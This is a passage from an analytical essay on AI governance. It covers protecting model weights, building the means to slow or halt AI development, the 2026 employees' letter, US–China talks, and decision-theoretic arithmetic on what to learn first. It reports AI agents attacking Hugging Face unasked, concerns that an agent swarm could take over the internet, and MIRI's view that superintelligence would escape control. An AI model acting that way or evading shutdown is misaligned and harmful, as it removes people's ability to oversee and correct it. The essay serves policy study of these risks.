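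Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then sabotage American projects, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these personal estimates give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. If they are roughly right, a government that forgoes SL5 for the sake of this kind of deterrence leaves its best models open to theft, even though the standoff it hopes for probably won't happen.

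But hardening also carries risks. A rival that sees an SL5 facility under construction can estimate when it will lose its chance to intervene, and may act before then. Gekker and colleagues warn that even publicly calling AI systems strategic assets could draw attention to their value and weakness.

Verification might reduce both dangers. If each government could confirm that the other was not secretly building a superintelligence, neither would need a way into the other's computers. Delaney recommends research on verification under either strategy, deterrence by sabotage or an American race. But that research would have to produce a working method before the new facilities opened.

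### Starting before the need is clear

Thiergart and colleagues mention that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. Gekker and colleagues' estimate, counted from July 2026, puts SL5, the highest level of protection, in mid-2031 at the earliest. If both dates were right, AI systems able to speed up AI research would lack that protection for about three years. The Task Force's more encouraging date of 2028 or 2029 is a target rather than a forecast.

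Money can shorten only some of the delay in securing model weights. A developer can tighten its access rules within weeks, but secure buildings and chips with the right security features take years to plan and build. Developers have to approach chipmakers while chip designs can still change. They also need time to vet staff, and may need new laws before the government can help.

Nevo and the Task Force both propose preparing for SL5 without committing to use it. Developers and governments would prepare the slowest parts now, and the Task Force wants a developer to be able to activate the full system within six months of deciding to. Until activation, researchers could keep working much as they do today. If the preparations cost $3 billion and the chance of needing SL5 is 10 percent, having SL5 in time would have to prevent more than $30 billion of harm, net of activation costs, to justify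 them.

The option is worth less in a fast takeoff because six months could be too long. A thief might also take the weights before the developer activates the system, and a company in a close race will be tempted to delay a decision that would slow its research. Preparing early would still save most of the five years.

RAND generally advises developers to complete one security level before paying for the next. But it says that developers that may need several levels within a few years should begin the slowest measures of the higher levels while still working on the lower ones. Such a developer may therefore need to choose a site for an SL5 data center while it is still trying to stop disloyal employees from copying its weights.

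## Building the ability to slow or stop AI development

Governments could now build what they would need to slow or stop AI development and decide later whether to use it, much as a developer can prepare for SL5. Someone who thinks a pause would be a mistake today may still want a pause to be possible in two years.

At present a company can pause its own work, but it can't make its competitors do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens this to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down rather than race, yet any company that slows down alone falls behind. Countries have the same problem, and no regulator has authority over them.

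### What governments would have to build

Governments would need to know where large training runs take place and have a way to check that developers keep to a limit. They would also need the legal authority to impose that limit and an agreed way to restart development.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they use so many chips and so much electricity. But a limit on them would miss much of the work that could make takeoff fast. AI systems that do AI research write code and run many small experiments, which from outside may look like ordinary customer use.

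Inspectors could tell the difference by rerunning some of the work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, points in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) to research showing that a model's internal calculations are exactly reproducible if the developer reports enough information. An inspector could pick a job at random, repeat it on another machine and see whether the results match. If a developer has misreported 1 percent of its jobs, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one:

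1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The method covers only chips that inspectors know about, and a company may have to show them customers' data or its own secrets.

How good the inspections must be depends on what a cheat could gain. Suppose a secret project is worth *G* to the cheat if nobody finds it and costs *L* if somebody does. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection, *d*, is high enough:

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

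If a project brings a gain of 40 when it goes undetected and a loss of 60 when it is found, inspectors need a better than 40 percent chance of finding it to deter it. In a fast takeoff the gain might be 140, and they would need a better than 70 percent chance.

The US government already has some legal authority to restrict AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Both interventions restricted access to finished models, but a limit on training or automated research would probably need new law. Companies can't simply agree on such a limit themselves, because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to limit production.

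The rule for restarting can decide whether anyone accepts a slowdown. Any government could end the slowdown if its limits lapse unless all governments renew them, and any could prolong it if the limits last until all are satisfied that AI is safe. A country that benefits from the delay may want to prolong it. A sudden restart is also dangerous. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year through a two-year halt, developers would resume with about six times as much. Governments would therefore have to lift the limits in steps or restrict chip production during the halt.

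### The Off Switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, wants to build this ability because it expects to need it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand. They favor an eventual global halt to development of the most advanced AI, possibly for decades, until researchers have good reason to think progress can safely resume.

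They compare this path with three others and rate the risks of each.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop, then stop | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races for superintelligence and global control of AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies make most of the decisions, as they do today | High | High | Mid | Mid |
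| Threat of Sabotage | Countries keep AI weak by threatening one another's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Lock-in means that a harmful political order, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments. The first column matters most to them because they think superintelligence built soon would by default escape human control and probably cause human extinction. Someone who thinks this unlikely could accept every other rating and still reject a halt because it would delay medical and economic benefits for decades.

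The case for an Off Switch depends less on that belief. Barnett and Scher note that the same monitoring would help governments counter terrorism and other threats, and they think it should be uncontroversial that humanity can stop a dangerous technology if it wants to.

MIRI's *Summary* of the paper describes how governments might use the switch. After an AI disaster that most people recognized as a warning, the United States or a group of countries could order a short pause and use it to negotiate a long moratorium. Specialized AI for medicine and biology could continue. But MIRI adds that a catastrophe may come without such a warning, so governments might have to act sooner.

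### The letter from AI company employees

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 a day later, by Mowshowitz's count. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

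By one rough count, the signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. Senior signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signers disagree about whether to use the tools, as four from OpenAI show. Dean Ball doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Another, who signed as viemccoy, opposes stopping and promises to fight any permanent pause. Leo Gao believes survival depends on a coordinated slowdown, and Micah Carroll can imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban.

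They may also turn out to disagree about what to build. A government needs inspectors at a handful of companies to make them spend three more months on testing. An indefinite ban requires it to monitor every data center in the world that could train a dangerous model, and to keep monitoring as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Ball thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with, which is plausible for a testing delay but much less so for an indefinite ban.

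Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter progress but thought it understated the danger. He thought the signers should have asked for an option to stop before automated research ran out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with him on the merits but expected that many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

### Amodei's three steps

By September, Amodei wanted to start slowing AI development. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

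His first step is for every leading company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can check how the company trains its models and whether it keeps its promises. Banks already have a similar arrangement, with regulators who sit among the staff. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it.

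Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now researchers have plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the option to slow down has become more valuable as models have improved, even without counting the growing danger.

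Embedded evaluators could also observe automated research, which chip counts would miss. Anthropic committed to admitting them immediately, and OpenAI followed. But Mowshowitz wrote in December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that neither was providing the full access it had promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. If American evaluators can't get full access to American companies that invited them in, Chinese inspectors are unlikely to get it, and American inspectors are just as unlikely to get full access to Chinese companies.

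In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a halt. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. He instead proposes legal speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz wants to know whether Amodei would accept an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer affects what governments should build, since a speed limit needs much less machinery than a halt.

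### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI but have not agreed to any limit on its development. They held a first dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next round was planned for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

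The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Common tests would be useful for a later agreement, because the governments would need a shared measure of when to slow down and when to restart.

The incident channel has a more immediate use. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid, the first government would have to persuade the second that it had not ordered an attack. But shortly before the presidents met again in November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that outside observers were still asking what counts as an incident and who would answer the call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told reporters that an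 AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

That meeting, in Shenzhen, produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

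It is unclear whether the incident channel was working by early December. Even a working channel would not provide any of the four things governments need for a slowdown. But it could give them earlier warning, and either government can leave the talks without losing much.

### When the option is worth its price

The earlier example with invented scores gives a rough idea of what the ability to slow down is worth. A government that pushes ahead and can't change course averages 41.25 points. If it could switch to a joint slowdown in every situation where that scores higher, it would average 63.75, so the ability would be worth up to 22.5 points.

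But the government has to learn in time that it should switch. Suppose it always does so in a slow takeoff, and does so with probability *f* in a fast one. If it learns too late, it goes on pushing ahead. The ability is then worth

11.25 + 11.25*f* points.

So the ability would be worth building even if doing so subtracted up to 11.25 points and the warning always came too late in a fast takeoff. Once the government has the ability, it also has to decide whether to wait before using it. Using it immediately yields 55 points and waiting yields 52.5 + 11.25*f*, before subtracting the same points for building it from both. Waiting is better only if *f*, the chance of a usable warning in a fast takeoff, is above about 22 percent. A government that doubts it will get such a warning therefore has reason to slow down as soon as it can.

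In these calculations, the ability has the same average value in fast and slow takeoffs if the warning comes in time. In reality, it may well be worth more in a fast one. If AI has made research ten times faster, each month of delay holds back ten months of ordinary progress, which gives safety researchers far more time relative to the systems they are studying. But if governments take three months after the first alarm to stop development, developers make 30 months of ordinary progress in the meantime.

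The time needed to build this ability is an even bigger problem. MIRI says that the infrastructure could take years to build. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, says that many experts consider an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, plausible within two years. If both are right, governments that wait for clear evidence of a fast takeoff may start too late.

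The ability to slow or stop AI development can also be lost over time. MIRI considers chip controls promising because so few companies can make advanced chips, but expects them to become much less useful if production spreads before they are in place. A halt on new training would not stop people from using capable models whose weights are already public, which is a serious weakness if AI helps attackers more than defenders.

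The ability to slow or stop AI development is worth most when the lead is narrow, because a developer with a wide lead can slow down for a while by itself. If nobody ever needs this ability, governments lose what they spent on inspectors and research, and companies can't recover some of the secrecy they gave up, because inspectors still know what they saw after they are dismissed.

Some parts of the ability to slow or stop AI development are worth having even if the rest is never finished. Tim Fist, whose suggestions Mowshowitz endorses, would start with government expertise, transparency about AI development and better enforcement of chip export controls. Mowshowitz would begin diplomatic work at the same time, because domestic preparation can't replace it.

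### Repression, misuse and the fear of a permanent halt

A government that can stop dangerous AI can also stop AI it merely dislikes. It could cut off an opposition newspaper's computing power or refuse permits to companies that won't cooperate with its police. The risk of abuse grows if enforcement extends beyond chips. MIRI's list of measures includes restricting the publication of some algorithms and steering key researchers towards safer work, and a repressive government could easily misuse both. Barnett and Scher rate the lock-in risk of their preferred path "Mid", no better than their rating for leaving companies alone.

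MIRI replies that any safe path through advanced AI requires some coordination, which leaves fewer people in control. It thinks this concentration of control would be more dangerous if one country won a race and then imposed a halt on everyone else, and that the danger would be relatively low if many countries built the off switch together. The argument is persuasive about the risk of one country dominating others. Joint control would protect citizens less, because governments that restrain each other abroad could each still use the system against critics at home. Limiting inspections to the largest data centers and having courts review every order would reduce that danger.

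Requiring two governments to agree before anyone uses the switch would also make abuse harder, but it would make a necessary stop less likely. If each government independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly ordering a stop and an 80 percent chance of ordering a necessary one, requiring both to agree would reduce the chance of a wrongful stop to 1 percent and the chance of a necessary one to 64 percent.

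The companies that help design the limits have a stake in them, because a slowdown that freezes everyone's position benefits whoever is ahead. Amodei leads one of the companies at the front. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to use chip controls and stronger protection against model theft to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies while they slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Even if his motives are sincere, Beijing has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it permanently behind.

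Having the tools ready may also tempt politicians to use them too early, for example after a frightening but minor incident. Mowshowitz answers that governments without good tools will use worse ones. The sudden suspension of Anthropic's models supports his argument, since officials relied on export law, which Congress did not write for this purpose. Stating the triggers in advance would make a hasty or biased decision easier to recognize. Developers would also know how close they could come to the limit without setting it off.

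Many opponents regard building the ability to slow or stop AI development as a first step towards a halt. Mowshowitz complains that they ignore the difference between preparing to slow down and doing it. Yet their suspicion is reasonable in MIRI's case, because MIRI says openly that it wants this ability in order to use it. The suspicion fits the employees' letter less well, since some signers would resist a halt. A law could keep preparation separate from a slowdown by creating inspections but requiring a separate vote for any limit, though in a fast takeoff the vote might take too long.

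The argument has not persuaded President Trump, whom VOA quotes as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A US government that wanted to keep the option of slowing or stopping AI development without accepting an international regulator could still build up its own team of inspectors and test verification methods bilaterally with China.

### Uncertainty as a reason to cooperate

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI strategy, argues that uncertainty itself gives rivals reason to prepare for a shift to cooperation. For example, suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth nothing, and a deal gives each side 50. Suppose also that the race has a 30 percent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. A country that thinks it has a chance *w* of winning if there is no disaster expects 70*w* from racing, so it should prefer the deal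 unless *w* is above about 71 percent.

Both countries can therefore be overconfident and still want a deal. If each gives itself a 65 percent chance of winning, they can't both be right, but each expects only 45.5 from racing. They don't have to agree on who is ahead. Learning the answer could make a deal harder, because a country that discovered it was almost certain to win might no longer want one.

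Two competitors may both find cooperation attractive for only a few months, until one of them makes a breakthrough. To reach an agreement in that time, they would need draft terms and inspection methods that their engineers had already tested. They can prepare these while they continue to compete.

Uncertainty about cheating, by contrast, makes a country less willing to accept a deal. A country that gives itself a 60 percent chance of winning expects a payoff of 42 from racing. If being cheated would leave it with nothing, it will accept a deal only when it puts the chance of being cheated below 16 percent.

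## Which unknown is most worth resolving

A government that can slow AI development might try to learn more about the lead, takeoff speed or the offense–defense balance before deciding whether to do so. This research takes money, time and skilled people, and it helps with the decision only if the findings could change what the government does. If a minister would agree to a joint slowdown whether takeoff was fast or slow, even a perfect forecast of takeoff speed would not help her decide whether to agree.

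In a 1961 textbook on decision theory, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out how to calculate the value of information. For each possible answer, one finds the best expected score any strategy could achieve, then averages those scores, weighted by the probability of each answer. The value of information is that average minus the expected score of the strategy one would have chosen without asking.

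### What each answer is worth in the example

In the example with invented scores, the joint slowdown had the best average over eight equally likely situations, at 55 points. A government that learned only the size of the lead would push ahead if it was wide, averaging 67.5, and slow down if it was narrow, averaging 57.5. Its overall average would be 62.5, a gain of 7.5 points. A government that learned only whether AI favors attackers or defenders would slow down in the first case and spread AI to defenders in the second, a gain of 6.25 points. Learning only the takeoff speed would gain nothing, because the slowdown has the best average whether takeoff is fast or slow.

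| What the government learns | Average score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 0 |
| Takeoff speed | 55 | 0 |
| Offense–defense balance | 61.25 | 6.25 |
| Lead | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| Lead and takeoff speed | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| Balance and takeoff speed | 63.75 | 8.75 |
| Lead and balance | 66.25 | 11.25 |
| All three | 71.25 | 16.25 |

Learning both the lead and the offense–defense balance is worth 11.25, less than the 13.75 total of their separate values. When the lead is wide and defenders have the advantage, the lead is a reason to push ahead and the balance is a reason to spread AI, but the government can do only one of these.

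Learning the takeoff speed adds nothing by itself, but it adds 2.5 points if the government already knows the offense–defense balance. If defenders have the advantage, spreading AI scores 85 on average in a slow takeoff, when they have time to install it, and only 40 in a fast one. If the government knows both the lead and the balance, learning the takeoff speed adds 5 points.

All these figures depend on the scores. Suppose governments can't negotiate and inspect quickly enough in a fast takeoff, so the slowdown scores 20 points lower in every fast situation. Its average falls to 45, which is still the highest of the three strategies, but pushing ahead scores higher than the slowdown when takeoff is fast. Learning the takeoff speed is then worth 6.25 points. Learning the lead or the offense–defense balance also becomes more valuable, because the strategy the government would choose without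 that information now scores lower.

| Change to the scores | Value of lead | Value of balance | Value of takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Slowdown 20 lower in fast takeoffs | 12.5 | 11.25 | 6.25 |
| Pushing ahead 10 lower when the lead is wide | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Slowdown 30 lower in fast takeoffs and 30 higher in slow ones | 7.5 | 6.25 | 11.25 |

Each unknown ranks first in at least one row. Two advisers may therefore disagree about which one to study because they disagree about how well a slowdown would work.

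The value also depends on how sure the government is. If it puts the chance of a wide lead at 50 percent, learning whether the lead is wide is worth 7.5 points. At 74 percent, where the government is nearly indifferent between pushing ahead and slowing down, learning this is worth about 11 points, and at 95 percent it is worth only about 2.

Intelligence agencies also cannot supply perfect knowledge. An assessment of the lead that is right 80 percent of the time is worth 1.75 points, down from 7.5 for perfect knowledge. If it is right less than 74 percent of the time, it is worth nothing, because a finding that the lead is wide would not be reliable enough to justify pushing ahead. An 80 percent reliable assessment of the offense–defense balance is worth only half a point.

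### What forecasters have measured

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to measure which questions about AI are most informative. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), asking each which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They then turned the answers into 75 questions that events could settle.

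Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. Both matter because an event that would change their minds a lot but will almost certainly never happen has little expected effect. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that will resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

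Even the best questions were not very informative. On a scale where 100 percent would mean learning everything about the extinction question, the highest-rated question scored 6.3 percent. It was about whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and society would respond ineffectually. The best question from a forecasting platform scored 0.3 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because people on those platforms choose questions that interest them and are not trying to find informative ones.

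Experts and superforecasters both learned a lot from questions about concrete harm, but the experts put more weight on whether developers would succeed in aligning AI with human intentions. Both groups were small, so this difference is weak evidence, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which the value of an answer depends on what the person asking already believes.

In spring 2023, the same institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven skeptics and eleven people concerned about AI risk spent eight weeks discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. At the end, the median skeptic put the chance at 0.12 percent and the median concerned participant put it at 20 percent. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

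The participants also looked for questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems that could, among other things, avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. One main source of the remaining disagreement was how long AI will take to far exceed people in every relevant field, which is closely related to takeoff speed. Experts will probably still disagree about the risk in 2030, so a government that waits for them to agree will probably not have acted by then.

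*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) tested whether AI systems can find informative questions themselves. For each of 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on world events, eight language models proposed a smaller question that would be settled within a given 30-day window. A model scored well if the market price of the original question moved a lot around the time the answer to the smaller one became known.

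The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for randomly chosen moments and 0.129 for the largest price movement in each window. For a market that starts at 50 percent, these scores are equivalent to moves to about 57, 55 and 71 percent, respectively. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Newer models may do better, but Dai and colleagues couldn't test them fairly on events that had already happened.

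Small differences in a question's wording greatly changed its score. For a market on whether jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, one model generated a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The market moved when the police arrested two suspects, so the first question scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, after the price had mostly adjusted, so the second scored only 0.002 bits. A government that waits for official confirmation that takeoff has begun could likewise find that the confirmation adds little to what earlier events had shown.

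Asking a forecaster what its conclusion depends on may not help much either. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which facts their forecasts would disagree on. They then generated many forecasts of the same event and identified the actual points of disagreement. The predicted and actual lists overlapped less than random lists did. The study tested only AI systems, but if people have the same weakness, a ministry would learn more by having several teams recommend a strategy independently and seeing where their reasoning differs.

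All these studies measure changes in belief, but a government needs to know which answers would change its strategy. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance that 60 percent of humanity would die was 1 percent or 25 percent. Evidence that raised his estimate from 1 to 25 percent would count as very informative in these studies but would not change his recommendation. In the invented example, by contrast, raising the chance of a wide lead from 73 to 75 percent changes the best strategy, even though it is a small change in belief.

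### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's crisis exercises come closer to measuring effects on strategy, because participants have to recommend a course of action. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, which took more than 1,400 hours of participants' time.

In the six runs that Predd, Chessen and Smith describe, participants learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have already reached it and wanted government support. Participants who expected a large first-mover advantage were more willing to consider steps that would help American developers but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether such an advantage would last.

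The strategy people favored also depended on which danger they feared more. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored speeding up American AI or obstructing China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

A different scenario, the crisis exercise that Smith and colleagues summarize, began with a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. The most valuable information for them was who had carried out the attack, which is not one of the three unknowns.

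The exercises can't rank the unknowns, because their designers decided what would be uncertain. A scenario about two rival crash programs leads participants to focus on who will be first. To measure the value of knowing the lead, RAND would have to run the same crisis with different groups, tell some that the American lead was two months and others that it was two years, and compare their recommendations. It could then do the same for takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance.

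### A model of the race to AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses game theory to work out when a country benefits from racing. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger, which includes misuse, loss of control and war. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*.

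If the rival holds back, a country gains by accelerating when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and a country that holds back alone has a 30 percent chance of being first. The left side is then 0.2 × 60 = 12. If the harm from the shared danger is 10, the country should accelerate. If the harm is 15, the country should hold back as long as its rival does.

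If one country accelerates, both suffer the loss *c* whatever the other does, so the other should accelerate too. Better estimates of the danger or the first-mover advantage then have no value within the model, because they can't change the choice. They become valuable only once each country can check that the other is holding back. This is a good argument for working on verification before spending heavily on forecasts.

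In a second version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* what each country earns when both hold back, and *F* what a country earns when it accelerates alone. If both countries commit to one pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is stable when

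((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

With the first set of numbers, the second bracket is 12 − 10 = 2. Holding back then has to yield 0.22 more per round than accelerating if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and 2 more if the chance is 50 percent. So when the advantage of being first outweighs the danger, restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer. If the danger were 15 instead of 10, the bracket would be negative, and restraint would become easier as AGI gets closer.

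None of the parameters exactly matches the lead, takeoff speed or the offense–defense balance. The countries start level, so there is no lead to learn. A fast takeoff might increase *A* − *B*, the gap between first and second place, and an advantage for attackers would raise *c*. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments know all the parameter values, and suggest dropping this assumption in later work. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

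### Why each unknown might matter most

Formal models give the most support to resolving uncertainty about the lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models rivals deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. In that model, a laggard with limited capabilities takes the risk only if it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A diplomat would therefore want to know the gap before deciding what to offer.

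But she would also need to know whether the lead will last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early leads that bring only temporary gains from those that reinforce themselves until the leader dominates economically. A government could know that it is exactly seven months ahead without knowing which kind of lead it has. If Jackson is right that the country that best limits AI's harms may benefit most overall, even a lasting capability lead may matter less than it seems.

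The offense–defense balance matters to many more governments than the lead does. Most countries have no leading AI developer and can't choose to push ahead. If we remove that strategy from the example, learning the lead is worth nothing, since the slowdown does better on average than spreading AI whether the lead is wide or narrow. Learning the balance is still worth 6.25 points. The balance also bears directly on publishing model weights, which no developer can reverse.

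The offense–defense balance is several unknowns, because it can differ by domain. An engineer can often repair a software flaw within days, but a new vaccine takes much longer. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, set in a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. A finding that AI helps defenders in computer security would have been of very little use to those participants.

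Takeoff speed affects how long any other finding remains true. An accurate estimate of the lead may hold for a year in a slow takeoff but only two weeks in a fast one. Takeoff speed also limits what a government can do with a finding. In the exercise about the two crash programs, recommendations depended on how much time participants thought they had. The zero for takeoff speed in the first table understates its importance because it is based on the assumption that the government can learn anything it likes before it has to choose, and takeoff speed partly determines whether it can.

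### Whether the answer comes in time

Suppose the government gets its answers in time only if takeoff is slow, and otherwise falls back on the slowdown. In the example, the value of learning the lead falls from 7.5 points to zero, because all of it came from pushing ahead in a fast takeoff with a wide lead, and the answer now comes too late in a fast takeoff. The value of learning the balance rises from 6.25 to 8.75 points, because the government no longer spreads AI in a fast takeoff, when defenders have too little time to use it.

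The three unknowns also differ in how early anyone can study them. Researchers can test parts of the offense–defense balance now, for example in computer security. The lead is harder to measure because rivals hide their best systems and may exaggerate or understate what they can do. Takeoff speed is the hardest to measure because much of the best evidence will appear only once AI is doing a large share of AI research.

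A late answer can still be useful if the first decision is reversible, such as a developer's decision to keep its model weights private.

### When the strategy changes the answer

The government's choices can change the lead, takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance, though the calculations so far treat all three as fixed. Pushing ahead may widen the lead or provoke a rival into closing it. A joint slowdown that limits automated research slows takeoff. Spreading AI to defenders improves their position but may help rivals catch up.

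This can make an accurate measurement worthless. In the example, a government that discovers it has a wide lead should push ahead, which averages 67.5 points against 52.5 for the slowdown. But suppose pushing ahead makes the rival race, and the lead becomes narrow with probability *r*. Pushing ahead then averages 67.5 − 52.5*r*, which is better than the slowdown only if *r* is below about 29 percent. Above that, the government should choose the slowdown whether its lead is wide or narrow today, so it gains nothing from measuring the lead and needs to know how the rival would respond instead.

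Even a purely defensive measure can provoke a response. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging may look like aggression to another. The all-out race that Frelinger and Mueller fear depends on how large each country expects the first-mover advantage to be, so evidence that the advantage is small would be most useful if both countries saw and believed it.

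Sharing information about the lead is riskier. A government acting alone can't expect to lose from a free and accurate answer, because it can ignore it, but rivals who both learn the answer may behave differently. In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), development teams can cut back on safety to finish first, and the danger grows as they learn more about one another's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds a more mixed result. States may take fewer risks when they discover they are far apart, and more when they discover they are nearly level. A government that finds the race is close may therefore do better to keep this to itself, though inspections under an agreement could reveal it.

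The offense–defense balance is probably the best of the three to study first. Researchers can start now, one field at a time, and the results are useful even to governments that will never lead in AI. The lead comes second, though it may come first for the countries and companies at the front if they also study how long it would last and how rivals would react. Takeoff speed may well have the largest consequences, but more forecasting is unlikely to settle it in time.

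Governments can instead try to make their plans depend less on takeoff speed. A government that needs twelve months to negotiate and impose a limit on AI development will be too late if takeoff lasts six months, but not if it lasts two years. If it can do the same in three months, it has time in either case.

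## Signs that would show which situation the world is in

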